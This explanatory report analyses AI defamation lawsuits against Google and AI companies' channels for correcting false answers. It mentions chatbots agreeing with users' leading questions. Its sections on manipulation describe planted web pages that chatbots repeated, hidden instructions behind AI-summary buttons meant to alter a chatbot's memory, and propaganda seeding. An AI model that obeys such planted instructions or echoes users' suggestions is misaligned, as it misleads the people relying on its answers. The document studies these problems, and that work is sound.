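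That inference is weaker than it would be for a newspaper. The judge compared the case to mass publication, and courts presume that somebody has read an article in a periodical. But a chatbot's users do not all read the same text, and the story about the shooting may have appeared only once. Even if 2.8 million people received some falsehood about Starbuck, it would not follow that any of them read the one about the shooting. Google's logs could show whether anyone did, at least for conversations it has kept, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

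Google also relied on *Walters*, which it read as requiring proof that the recipient believed the accusation. Delaware law has no such requirement. The judge added that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence about the warnings and Riehl's experience with ChatGPT. In Google's case, the judge had not been shown any disclaimer, and she declined to assume what it said or who had seen it.

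### Notice as evidence of actual malice

When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Showing that somebody in the organization had the relevant information is not enough. The evidence can be circumstantial, such as a motive for harming the plaintiff, an invented story or a refusal to correct a known error.

Starbuck relied mainly on notice and on the chatbot's statements about its own design. Judge Adams thought it possible that the two letters had identified the same 22 claims and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Neither side had given her the letters, so she did not know whether they mentioned any particular statement. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling its engineers. Adams answered that managing an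 AI tool is "certainly a team effort" and that she could not rule out that the legal department was part of the team. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but cited no case that required this.

The dates make it hard to accept that her first possibility holds for all 22 outputs. They all came after the letters, and the shooting story came more than nine weeks after the second letter. The letters could have identified that story only if Google's AI had already produced it before they were sent. That is easier to believe of the riot story, which came up four times in under two weeks.

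The posts on X had a different weakness, because they concerned other falsehoods, which came from Bard. The judge kept them in the case because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a design. The posts are some evidence that Google employees knew early on that its AI invented things about Starbuck, but they do little to show whether anyone in 2025 doubted a particular accusation.

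Even so, Starbuck alleges much more than Walters could show, because he says he warned Google before any of the 22 outputs appeared. Actual malice depends on what the publisher knew when it published. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court did not accept the newspaper's failure to retract as adequate evidence of malice, and a demand for a retraction usually arrives after the paper has gone out. A chatbot makes a new publication with every answer, so a complaint about one answer can reach the company before the next is published. This is the best reason to give notice more weight against an AI company than against a newspaper. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) applies Volokh's earlier argument about notice to Starbuck's complaint and adds that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's.

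### Can a chatbot testify about its own design?

According to the complaint, Google's AI also admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, Google would have defamed Starbuck on purpose, and he would hardly need his letters. The judge called the theory sensational but let it stand. Before seeing any evidence, she would not rule out that the AI can examine its own programming and had accurately reported what it found. Calvert (2026) repeats the word "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, whose subtitle asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker".

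The statement is very weak evidence of Google's intentions. A model answers questions about itself as it does questions about anyone else, by choosing probable words. Its training text or the company's hidden instructions may have included some facts about its design, but it cannot read its own weights like a document, and it has no access to what the company's executives are thinking. Unless Google had connected the chatbot to its usage records, the figure of 2,843,917 was probably invented, like the ex-wife, even though it looks like something from a database.

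Leading questions make matters worse. ABA Journal quotes Gemini describing its own "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. This matches his complaint, but chatbots often agree with whatever their users have just told them. Google's spokesperson likewise said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading.

The judge asked whether the AI's statements might sometimes be true. It would be more useful to ask whether Gemini had any information about the events it described. The parties could easily test this by putting Starbuck's questions to Gemini again with other people's names. If it also produces a confession to a plot against an unrelated person, its confession about Starbuck proves nothing. If the number of users it gives changes each time, that number proves nothing either. Starbuck also gains nothing by arguing that Google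 must stand by its chatbot's words, because a company can be responsible for a false statement, and his whole lawsuit depends on that.

The chatbot's answers may still help his lawyers decide what to ask for, such as usage logs, hidden instructions and any training examples that mention him. If they found an email in which an engineer proposed tuning the model against conservatives, that would prove his theory regardless of what the chatbot said.

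### Damages and a low threshold

Google argued that the case fell under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, and that Tennessee courts do not presume damages in defamation cases. But Tennessee's Supreme Court held in 2001 that a plaintiff does not need to show financial loss if there is evidence of humiliation, emotional distress or damaged standing in the community. Starbuck said he feared that somebody might attack him or his family over crimes he had not committed. His fear had grown after the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk, and the police had recently arrested a person for threatening to kill Starbuck. The judge found these allegations sufficient under either state's law. A claimant who has lost no job or contract can therefore still have a case, unless they testify, as Walters did, that the answer did not harm them.

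The ruling is a poor guide to who will win. In Delaware a claim survives if success is "reasonably conceivable", which the state's courts equate with possible. Federal courts set a somewhat higher standard and require a claim to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Under such rules a judge can rely on a series of possible events, as this one did with the letters, without thinking any of them likely. According to Volokh, the decision holds that Starbuck would have a legal basis for recovery if his allegations were true. At trial Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

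He has gained access to Google's records and staff. That access is expensive for Google and possibly embarrassing, so it may improve his chances of another settlement more than his chances of a verdict.

### *Keene v. Google*: three apologies

James "Jimmy" Keene had a similar complaint and better evidence of notice. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

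Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes at length from Judge Thomas Durkin's 14 September ruling in Chicago. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for his net worth read in Google's AI Overviews that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Google's software may have confused Keene, an informant, with the man he informed on. Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error.

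The judge let the claim proceed over three of the four overviews. The other described Keene as having been convicted of drug trafficking, which is close to what he admitted in 1997, although the conviction was later expunged.

According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google had argued in a January brief that the disclaimers on AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from taking them as fact. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found no disclaimer, so the judge left that dispute for later. Google also argued that anyone could click the link and see that Wikipedia did not support the overview. The judge thought a citation has the opposite effect, because it suggests to readers that they need not look further.

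He also found the comparison with *Walters* unpersuasive. Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had seen several signs that it was failing. Someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts, and Google itself describes search as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the standard in *Walters* allows the reader "time for reflection", but few people who look up a celebrity's net worth think about the answer for long. Keene's case also had to meet a stricter test than Starbuck's because it is in federal court.

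On 14 October Keene filed an amended complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). It alleges that Google failed to take reasonable steps over the 17 months since he first complained. In June 2026 an overview again described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina, in almost the same words as one from 2025. In July another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September he was described first as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and then as a man sentenced for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says that he never sold guns and that nobody ever charged him with a weapons offence. He names people who saw the same or similar results, which Starbuck has yet to do. It is unclear how much he wants, because he asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas, in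 a later paragraph.

Bot Mutiny reports that Keene is a limited public figure and will have to prove actual malice. The apologies should help him more than Starbuck's letters help Starbuck, because they suggest that somebody at Google had accepted that the statements were wrong, but they don't show what that person did next. An employee who removed the overview and honestly believed that the error was gone would not have acted with actual malice, however poor the fix. That belief is harder to defend after a third apology, unless the company had tested whether the correction held.

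### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*: lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar panel installer, may not have to prove actual malice. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed in state court in March of that year, concerns a claim in Google's AI Overviews that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company. The company says there was no such lawsuit and that none of the pages Google cited had reported one.

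Wolf River can identify a specific reader and the loss that followed. On 5 March 2025 a customer asked about the supposed lawsuit over misleading savings claims, high-pressure selling and hidden fees. The chief executive replied that the story was false, but the customer still cancelled a $150,000 contract, evidently trusting a neutral-looking summary with links over a denial from the accused company.

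In January 2026 a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, sent the case against Google back to state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). Google had 30 days to move it to federal court once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake. The plaintiff's papers had arrived with a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses, but Google waited 87 days. The judge did not rule on whether Google defamed anyone. The decision matters tactically because many large companies expect federal judges to dismiss cases more readily and fear that state courts favour local plaintiffs.

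According to the Volokh Conspiracy, this claim is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. If Wolf River has to prove only negligence, it might win its claim over the first false overview, which appeared before it had complained to anyone, by showing that a reasonably careful company would have checked whether the linked pages mentioned a lawsuit.

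Wolf River will find it harder to prove the amount of its damages than to prove fault. One $150,000 contract is less than 1% of $24.7 million, and by June 2025 the company estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. The other specific losses it alleges seem to amount to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Homeowners who read the overview and called another installer without telling Wolf River left no record of why they did so. To prove those losses, the company would need sales figures and a way to separate the effect of the overviews from everything else that affects demand for solar panels.

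### Whose knowledge counts?

The rule that actual malice must be proved on the part of the people responsible for a statement suits a newspaper, where the reporter who hears a denial can also change the story. At Google, by Starbuck's account, knowledge of the problem was spread among different people. Sonnenberg knew about it but could not solve it, and the legal department had the letters. The engineers who could have added a filter may not have been told.

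Applied literally, the rule would reward a company for keeping complaints away from its engineers. Courts can avoid this because reckless disregard includes deliberately avoiding the truth, which a company would be doing if it offered a complaint form but let nobody act on the complaints. A company that takes three weeks to work through a backlog would not be deliberately avoiding the truth, although its delay might be negligent.

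A workable rule would treat the people a company appoints to receive and decide complaints as among those responsible for its AI's output. A complaint sent through the official form would then give the company knowledge once a member of staff had read it. A post on X tagging a chief executive normally would not, since chief executives must receive thousands of such posts. It would if an employee replied, as Sonnenberg did. Companies could then predict when their duty begins, and people like Starbuck would know where to write.

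Such a rule still assumes that a human being reads the complaint. Many companies already let software sort their mail, and if only a model has read a complaint, nobody has a guilty state of mind. Delaware may soon face a more extreme version of this problem. Less than two weeks before the Starbuck ruling, officials there proposed a new legal form that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). If such a firm had no staff, courts would have to stop looking for a responsible person or let the firm escape liability to public figures. Private claimants would face less difficulty, because negligence depends on what a careful company should have known.

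### Does one complaint cover the next wording?

Keene's later overviews show that a complaint about one false claim does not put a company on notice of a different one. The claim that he was serving a life sentence in Butner returned almost word for word, so Google could hardly say it had not been told. A life sentence "for multiple convictions" and one for murdering three women are also similar enough for one complaint to cover both. But knowing that Keene is not in prison for life does not tell Google whether he sold guns, so it could claim ignorance on that point until he complained about it, which he has now done in court.

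German injunctions extend to new wordings with the same core meaning, and an American court could read a complaint in the same way. This would help people like Brian Hood, about whom a model keeps repeating one accusation, and a company could build a filter for that accusation. It would help Starbuck less, because Google's AI kept producing accusations of new crimes, so a list of the ones he had already denied would always be out of date.

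Starbuck would have to show that the company knew the model was unreliable about him in particular. The judge in *Walters* did not accept general awareness of errors as actual malice, but a model's error rate can be very different for a particular subject. Suppose a model describes Starbuck's career correctly in 95 answers out of 100 and falsely attributes a crime to him in the other five. Although most of its answers are correct, the next crime it attributes to him is almost certainly false, and the company can know this before anyone reads it. If the company has run such a test and still lets the model answer questions about his criminal record, it comes close to disregarding a probable falsehood. Starbuck's list of 22 outputs does not establish such a rate, because the opinion does not include the number of questions he asked or their wording.

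A duty this broad would be dangerous if it applied to every accusation, because a politician with a real conviction could complain about a few of the model's mistakes and expect it to stop mentioning crimes altogether. The duty should therefore cover only accusations for which the model has no source, as in Volokh's proposal. All three plaintiffs could still have benefited, since Starbuck says Google's AI invented the sources it cited, and Keene and Wolf River say the linked pages did not contain the accusations.

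## Correction channels now in use or proposed, and how they can be misused

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and xAI all offer some way to report a false answer. A complaint is more useful, and harder for the company to disown later, if it goes through the company's own form. Robby Starbuck instead tagged Google executives on X, and the publishers who sued Google in Munich first emailed an address that did not take complaints. Most of the formal procedures are for individuals with rights over their personal data, so a firm accused of fraud in a chatbot's answer may find only a feedback button.

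### What people can send to each company

The most detailed instructions are in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI through its Privacy Portal to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers because it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They must supply:

- the personal details that appear in the answers;
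- links to the specific chats;
- detailed reasons;
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID;
- a contact email address.

OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, its effect on them and whether it came from an official source. OpenAI is more inclined to remove information that is clearly incorrect, especially if a court decision or similar source settles the matter, but it warns that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts".

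These criteria resemble the ones search engines use for delisting. They suit a request to hide an old but genuine conviction better than a request to remove an invented one, because the public has no interest in knowing about a crime that never happened, so there is nothing to weigh against the request. An applicant like Arve Hjalmar Holmen could send a clean criminal record, but not a court ruling that he did not kill his sons, since nobody had accused him of it.

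The instructions concern removal, but OpenAI's privacy policy, as reproduced by the document-tracking website ConductAtlas, also lets people ask for a correction. OpenAI (2026) reports that in 2024 it received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide and completed 739,248 of them at least in part. Most of these presumably came from users deleting their own data, which software can do automatically, so the figures don't show how OpenAI handles a dispute over a false accusation.

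Anthropic asks for the person's name and email address, screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt, and any web addresses that Claude cited. It decides each request under local law and may decline it, for example if the public has an interest in the information. According to a policy clause on ConductAtlas, Anthropic will make "a reasonable effort" to correct inaccurate output but may not always be able to.

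xAI (2025) makes almost the same promise to people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. They can use its privacy portal even if they have never used Grok, though xAI may ask them to confirm their identity. Its general policy also mentions a right to appeal its decisions, as ConductAtlas records. Both companies promise to try and say that the technology may prevent them from succeeding. In Europe that caveat has limited legal value, because the data-protection authorities' taskforce on ChatGPT rejected technical impossibility as a general excuse.

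Google has separate correction procedures for its chatbot, Gemini, and its search engine. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, some privacy laws let people ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. They can file a request in the Help Center or choose "Report legal issue" in the menu below an answer.

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users who want to report an overview to click the thumbs-down icon, select "Report a problem" and choose a category. Google automatically receives the search query and results, so the user doesn't have to document them. Google promises to use the feedback for improvements, but not to reply. Searchers can choose a filter that shows only web links, but a person or organization described in an overview cannot make other people use it.

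Google also accepts legal removal requests. Companies can use this route too, because the grounds include defamation. Google's legal help pages include an appeal procedure and a misuse policy. If content breaks a local law, Google typically restricts it only in that country, so a person with customers in several countries may need more than one request.

Microsoft mostly directs people to general feedback tools. Users of its chatbot, Copilot, can click a flag below an answer or select "Give feedback" in the settings. Microsoft promises to review this feedback, a job it assigns to its operations teams (Microsoft, 2026). A more specific channel can be hard to find. In *hallucination reporting in Microsoft Copilot search results* (O'hEidhin, 2025), a user asked on Microsoft's support forum in November 2025 how to report a hallucination about Irish bank holidays. The reply, which was written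 by AI, contained no specific procedure and suggested the company's Security Response Center, which deals mainly with software vulnerabilities.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has more options. Microsoft's *Privacy support and requests* links to a form that Europeans can use to ask Bing to block results for their name. *How to report a concern or contact Bing* directs businesses to Bing Places, where they can correct their listings. A plumber can use Bing Places to fix a wrong telephone number, but it isn't designed for correcting a Copilot answer that accuses the plumber of fraud.

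Meta has apparently reduced what people can request. According to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*, an earlier form let people ask to access, download or correct information from third parties, ask to delete it, or raise a concern about an answer from Meta's AI. Saltman's *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data* found only the last option left, and reaching it took nine steps and three pop-ups. The article promotes a tool for deleting social media posts, but it quotes the form's text, in which Meta declines to let people correct third-party information used to develop its AI. Meta explains that Meta AI users can also report a source or link behind an answer. This is useful when the source is false, but it is unfair to the source when the model has misread it.

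### Proof from somebody else's conversation

Most of these procedures assume that the complainant has seen the answer, but complainants usually hear about it from a customer or employer. OpenAI asks for links to the chats, which the customer or employer would have to create and share. Anthropic accepts screenshots, which makes its procedure easier for someone in this position. A person with neither a link nor a screenshot can ask the chatbot about themselves, but it may give a different answer.

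Evidence of a false answer may also disappear. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. It keeps temporary chats with the user's account for 72 hours. Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, and users can delete them sooner. Someone who hears about a false answer a year later may still find a record of it if the person who received it has not deleted it.

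Clicking a feedback icon is a weak way to give notice. Once trained staff have reviewed feedback on Gemini, Google stores it separately from the sender's account, so a plaintiff would have trouble finding the report to prove that Google knew about a falsehood. A legal request, or a lawyer's letter that quotes the answer, leaves a dated record with the sender's name. Having such a record matters most for firms, which generally cannot use the personal-data forms.

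Even an official procedure may not lead to a useful reply. In a 2024 comment to California's privacy regulator, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy described its researchers' requests to AI companies for personal data. Neither OpenAI's reply nor Microsoft's included what a model writes about the requester. OpenAI sent an automated message about exporting chats, deleting an account and correcting data. Microsoft made the requester authenticate a Microsoft account, then provided files about that account's product use and searches.

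Public pressure can work better, at least for people with influence. In July 2024, after Joe Biden withdrew from the American presidential race, Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. Five secretaries of state sent an open letter in August, and X then began directing Grok's users to Vote.gov when they asked about elections, Fortune (2024) reported. The officials said Grok had repeated the falsehood for ten days. The link was effective because the government already had a website with the right answer, but few private individuals have a comparable source.

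A company's first correction does not always last. The German court reporter Martin Bernklau found that Copilot was accusing him of crimes he had reported on, including child abuse and fraud, and giving out his contact details. Microsoft removed the false claims, but they later reappeared, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 770*.

### Five proposed procedures

Proposals for better channels differ in who decides whether a statement is false and in what happens to the statement afterwards.

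Eugene Volokh's version of notice and correction makes the AI company responsible for checking a reported claim and filtering it out if it has no source. The James Madison Institute's proposal also relies on notice to the company. Neither proposal specifies how many days the company has to act.

Existing laws set very different deadlines. American platforms have 48 hours to remove intimate images, the GDPR gives companies a month to answer a request, and the uniform correction act gives publishers 45 days. Two days may be enough to recognize an intimate photograph, but not to investigate whether a builder kept a customer's deposit. If the deadline is too short, a company will grant doubtful requests to avoid liability. A law could instead give the company a few days to withhold any accusation of crime for which it can find no source, and a month to resolve everything else.

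Frank Pasquale proposed attaching a reply to search results. For a chatbot, the subject of a disputed claim would prove their identity and submit a short factual statement, and the company would show a link to it beside answers that contain the claim. A reply has an advantage over removal when the company cannot tell who is right. If the company wrongly accepts a corrupt official's reply, readers can still see the accurate report, which removal would have hidden.

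A registry of verified facts would aim to prevent errors before they occur. A person would prove their date of birth or professional licence once, and several AI services could retrieve the entry. Bing Places already does something similar for business listings. Another partial model is ClaimReview, a format that Duke University's Reporters' Lab developed with Google and others in 2015 so that software could read fact-checkers' verdicts. Google announced in June 2025 that it would stop displaying these verdicts in search results. In 2024 the technologist Jeremy Howard proposed llms.txt, a file in which website owners summarize their site for language models. Nobody checks these summaries, so the file is closer to a reply than to a verified entry.

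Such a registry is best at recording simple facts with an official source. It could record which of two dentists has lost her licence, but a list of crimes that people have not committed would be absurd and would spread accusations. One false entry in the registry could also change the answers of every service that relied on it.

Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit* reports that legal scholars have drawn parallels with American credit-reporting rules and suggested changing who is responsible for accuracy, traceability and correction. Applied to a chatbot, the credit-report procedure might work like this:

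1. The subject disputes a specific statement.
2. The company searches its records of retrieved pages and the web for a source.
3. If it finds one, it sends the publisher the subject's evidence and asks for a response.
4. Within 30 days it corrects or withholds any statement that nobody can support.
5. It gives the subject the result and, if they ask, notifies users who received the statement.

The last step would depend on which conversations the company still had. Google and Microsoft keep conversations for 18 months by default, so they could often go back the six months that credit agencies do when notifying most recipients, but not always the two years they do for employers.

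Article 21 of the Digital Services Act provides a template for an independent appeal body. It lets European users of online platforms take disputes to certified organizations such as the Ireland-based Appeals Centre Europe. Extending this to chatbots would require new legislation or voluntary agreements, because a chatbot's answers do not fit the act's definition of hosting. An appeal body would also need access to the model, because reviewers would have to ask a chatbot many questions to judge whether it has stopped repeating an accusation, whereas a Facebook post looks the same to every reviewer. xAI offers a right of appeal, but it is not independent because the company reviews its own decision.

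### Changing answers without asking anyone

People who want different answers from a model can publish a page instead of filing a request. If the model retrieves the page, its answer may change without anyone reviewing the claim. Marketers call this generative engine optimization.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023). They built a benchmark of 10,000 search queries, rewrote web pages in nine different ways and measured how prominently each page appeared in a model's answer. The most successful changes, such as adding quotations, statistics or references, increased a page's visibility by up to 40%. Pages that ranked lower in the search results gained the most. Adding references raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115%, while the top-ranked page lost about 30%.

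The study measured prominence rather than truth. A falsely accused plumber could use the same techniques to get a denial noticed, and a company could use them to distract from a real fraud conviction. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the University of Toronto, found that AI search services strongly favoured third-party coverage over companies' own websites and social media. This protects readers from some self-promotion, but it also makes an honest denial on the plumber's own website less effective and rewards people who can get favourable articles onto other sites.

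Consultants already sell help with keeping negative content out of AI answers. A Search Engine Journal article on removing such content before AI answers cite it advises readers to check whether the page contains a specific factual error and whether they have a court order, dismissal or expungement. If neither applies, especially when the page is on a legitimate news or government site, the article recommends "suppression", which generally means getting other pages to rank above that page. It is therefore recommending suppression for pages that are probably accurate. The article shows what consultants sell, but it isn't evidence of how well their services work.

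Planting a false claim in chatbot answers can take little effort when nobody else has written about the subject. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a post on his own website that called him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters and cited a made-up championship. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. This was a single experiment on a silly topic, so it does not show how often such attempts succeed. But the same problem could affect a little-known dentist, because a search for her name may also bring up only one page that answers the question.

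Some companies try to influence a chatbot's memory of a user instead of its search results. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had placed them behind buttons for summarizing a page with AI, to try to get the user's chatbot to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft did not establish how many of these attempts worked. Competitors would find the altered answers particularly hard to discover, because only the affected users would receive them.

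The best-studied large campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's sites. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to write misinformation. The 33% is an average over all three kinds of prompt, so a reader who asked a neutral question would probably have encountered fewer falsehoods.

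*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, reported much less repetition. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 answers. About 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were unverified. The references appeared mainly in answers about topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

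By August 2026, the chatbots that NPR and NewsGuard tested were mostly debunking foreign propaganda. Germain's test better shows what one determined person can do in a dispute about a small firm, because journalists have rarely investigated such firms.

Planted pages can also corrupt a formal correction channel. An employee reviewing a request will probably search the web for evidence, and may find articles that the requester paid for. The employee should therefore look for original documents, such as a court file, rather than count the web pages that support the request.

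### When reviewers are right nine times out of ten

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and the consequences depend heavily on who sends the correction requests. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests to correct statements about people, and its reviewers judge 90% of them correctly. A request is unfounded if the statement it disputes is true.

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 correction requests and grant 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the unfounded ones. If 400 requests are unfounded, the reviewers grant 540 valid requests and 40 unfounded ones, so 7% of the 580 changes remove a true statement. If 800 are unfounded, they grant 180 valid requests and 80 unfounded ones, and the share of changes that remove a true statement rises to 31%.

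| Unfounded requests out of 1,000 | Valid requests granted | Valid requests refused | Unfounded requests granted | Share of changes that remove a true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 540 | 60 | 40 | 7% |
| 800 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 31% |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |

To judge its correction channel, a company therefore needs to know both how accurate its reviewers are and what proportion of requests are unfounded. It could estimate that proportion by thoroughly investigating a random sample. The proportion may rise as reputation firms learn to use the channel, especially now that a language model can write hundreds of plausible complaints for almost nothing. With 800 unfounded requests, the reviewers would have to reject more than 98% of them to bring the share of changes that are harmful back to 7%.

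The company could have a second reviewer check each request and make a change only if both reviewers approve it. If their mistakes are independent, the company would grant 162 of the 200 valid requests and only 8 of the 800 unfounded ones. Harmful changes would fall to about 5% of all changes made, but the number of valid requests refused would nearly double, from 20 to 38. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a good forgery may deceive both reviewers.

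An appeal body could make matters worse if only people whose requests were refused can use it. Suppose that all of them appeal, and that the appeal body is also right 90% of the time. It would grant 18 of the 20 valid requests that the company had refused, but also 72 of the 720 unfounded ones. In total, the company would then have made 198 good changes and 152 bad ones, so 43% of its changes would remove a true statement. Someone with an interest in keeping the statement, such as the newspaper that reported it, needs an equal right to appeal.

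Refusing a valid correction request can leave an innocent person labelled a criminal. Granting an unfounded one might remove only an unimportant detail, or it might hide a surgeon's disciplinary record. The company can reduce both kinds of error by first checking whether each disputed statement has a source. If it finds no source for an accusation, it can withhold the accusation without deciding whether it is true, because a model should not make accusations without evidence. Reviewers can then spend their time on statements that somebody has published.

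### What safeguards cost an honest complainant

Each safeguard against false requests also burdens people who make valid ones. The burden is often heavier for an individual who complains once than for a reputation firm that spreads the work over hundreds of cases.

Identity checks prevent strangers from changing what a model writes about someone, and they help in mix-ups between people with the same name. Most people can send a copy of their passport in a few minutes, but some have no suitable document, and others will reasonably hesitate to give more personal data to a company whose product has just made false statements about them. The checks also don't prevent misuse by the person described, such as a politician who wants a genuine conviction to disappear. A company should therefore accept alternatives to a government ID, delete the copy after checking it, and not treat proof of identity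 as evidence about the disputed statement.

Requiring evidence is better at stopping such requests, but meeting the requirement can cost as little as copying a certificate or as much as a lawsuit. The strictest rule, requiring a court judgment, would exclude almost everyone. MarTech's *Google thaws (a little) on defamation cases* describes a company that spent two years and several hundred thousand dollars pursuing a court order over a page on the complaints site Ripoff Report, after which Google declined its removal request. The article is by a reputation consultant who relied on lawyers' accounts, so the case may not be typical, but few plumbers, for example, could afford even a much cheaper lawsuit.

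Forms designed for web pages are also hard to use for AI answers. Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders* asks for the order, the address of each page, the exact text and the relevant part of the order. An AI Overview has no lasting address of its own, and its text may have changed by the time a judge signs the order. Google could accept a dated copy and the search terms instead. It would be fairer still if the type of statement determined who must supply evidence. A complainant would have to support a challenge to a published report, while the company would have to produce a source for an accusation that its model appears to have invented.

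Public logs let outsiders find abuse that reviewers miss. Google reports many removals to the Lumen database and, where possible, tells searchers that results are missing. It generally shares the court order behind a removal unless the order is confidential. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) recounts how the targets of bogus removal demands investigated court files and the people behind the demands, then asked courts and Google to restore the material, which they could not have done without records.

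A public log can, however, repeat the accusation against an ordinary complainant. An entry recording that Holmen asked OpenAI to remove a claim that he murdered his children would be a permanent, searchable page connecting him with murder. A log for chatbots should therefore leave out the names of private people and the wording of invented accusations. It could still publish the number of requests, the proportion granted, the kinds of evidence and the names of firms that file many requests. Approved researchers could see the full entries. Requests from governments and public officials should be disclosed more fully, because voters have an interest in knowing what officials want hidden.

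A counter-notice lets the other side object to a complaint. Under American copyright law, a service that receives a valid one must normally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. In a dispute over a chatbot's answer, the company could notify the publisher whose page supports the statement and give it a week or two to respond. Meanwhile, the chatbot could attribute the claim to that publisher and mention the dispute. The wait delays any correction. The notice may also alert a hostile website to the complaint, so the company should forward the evidence without the complainant's address or ID. If an accusation has no source, the company has nobody to notify and should not delay the correction.

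Penalties for misusing a correction channel can also deter honest people, unless they are confident of avoiding them. American copyright law makes anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement in a notice liable for damages, but such cases are hard to win because the victim has to prove what the sender knew. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms temporarily suspend those who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. This penalty is easier to apply and hardly affects a person with one complaint, but a reputation firm can get around it by opening a new account. India's fines for false or frivolous grievances are more likely to discourage someone who knows that an accusation against them is false but has no document to prove it.

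A fairer penalty would apply only to forged documents and deliberate lies, while repeated unfounded requests would lead to suspension. A company could also require firms that file for paying clients to register, name the client and leave a deposit, which they would lose if they submitted a forgery. Individuals filing on their own behalf would pay nothing.
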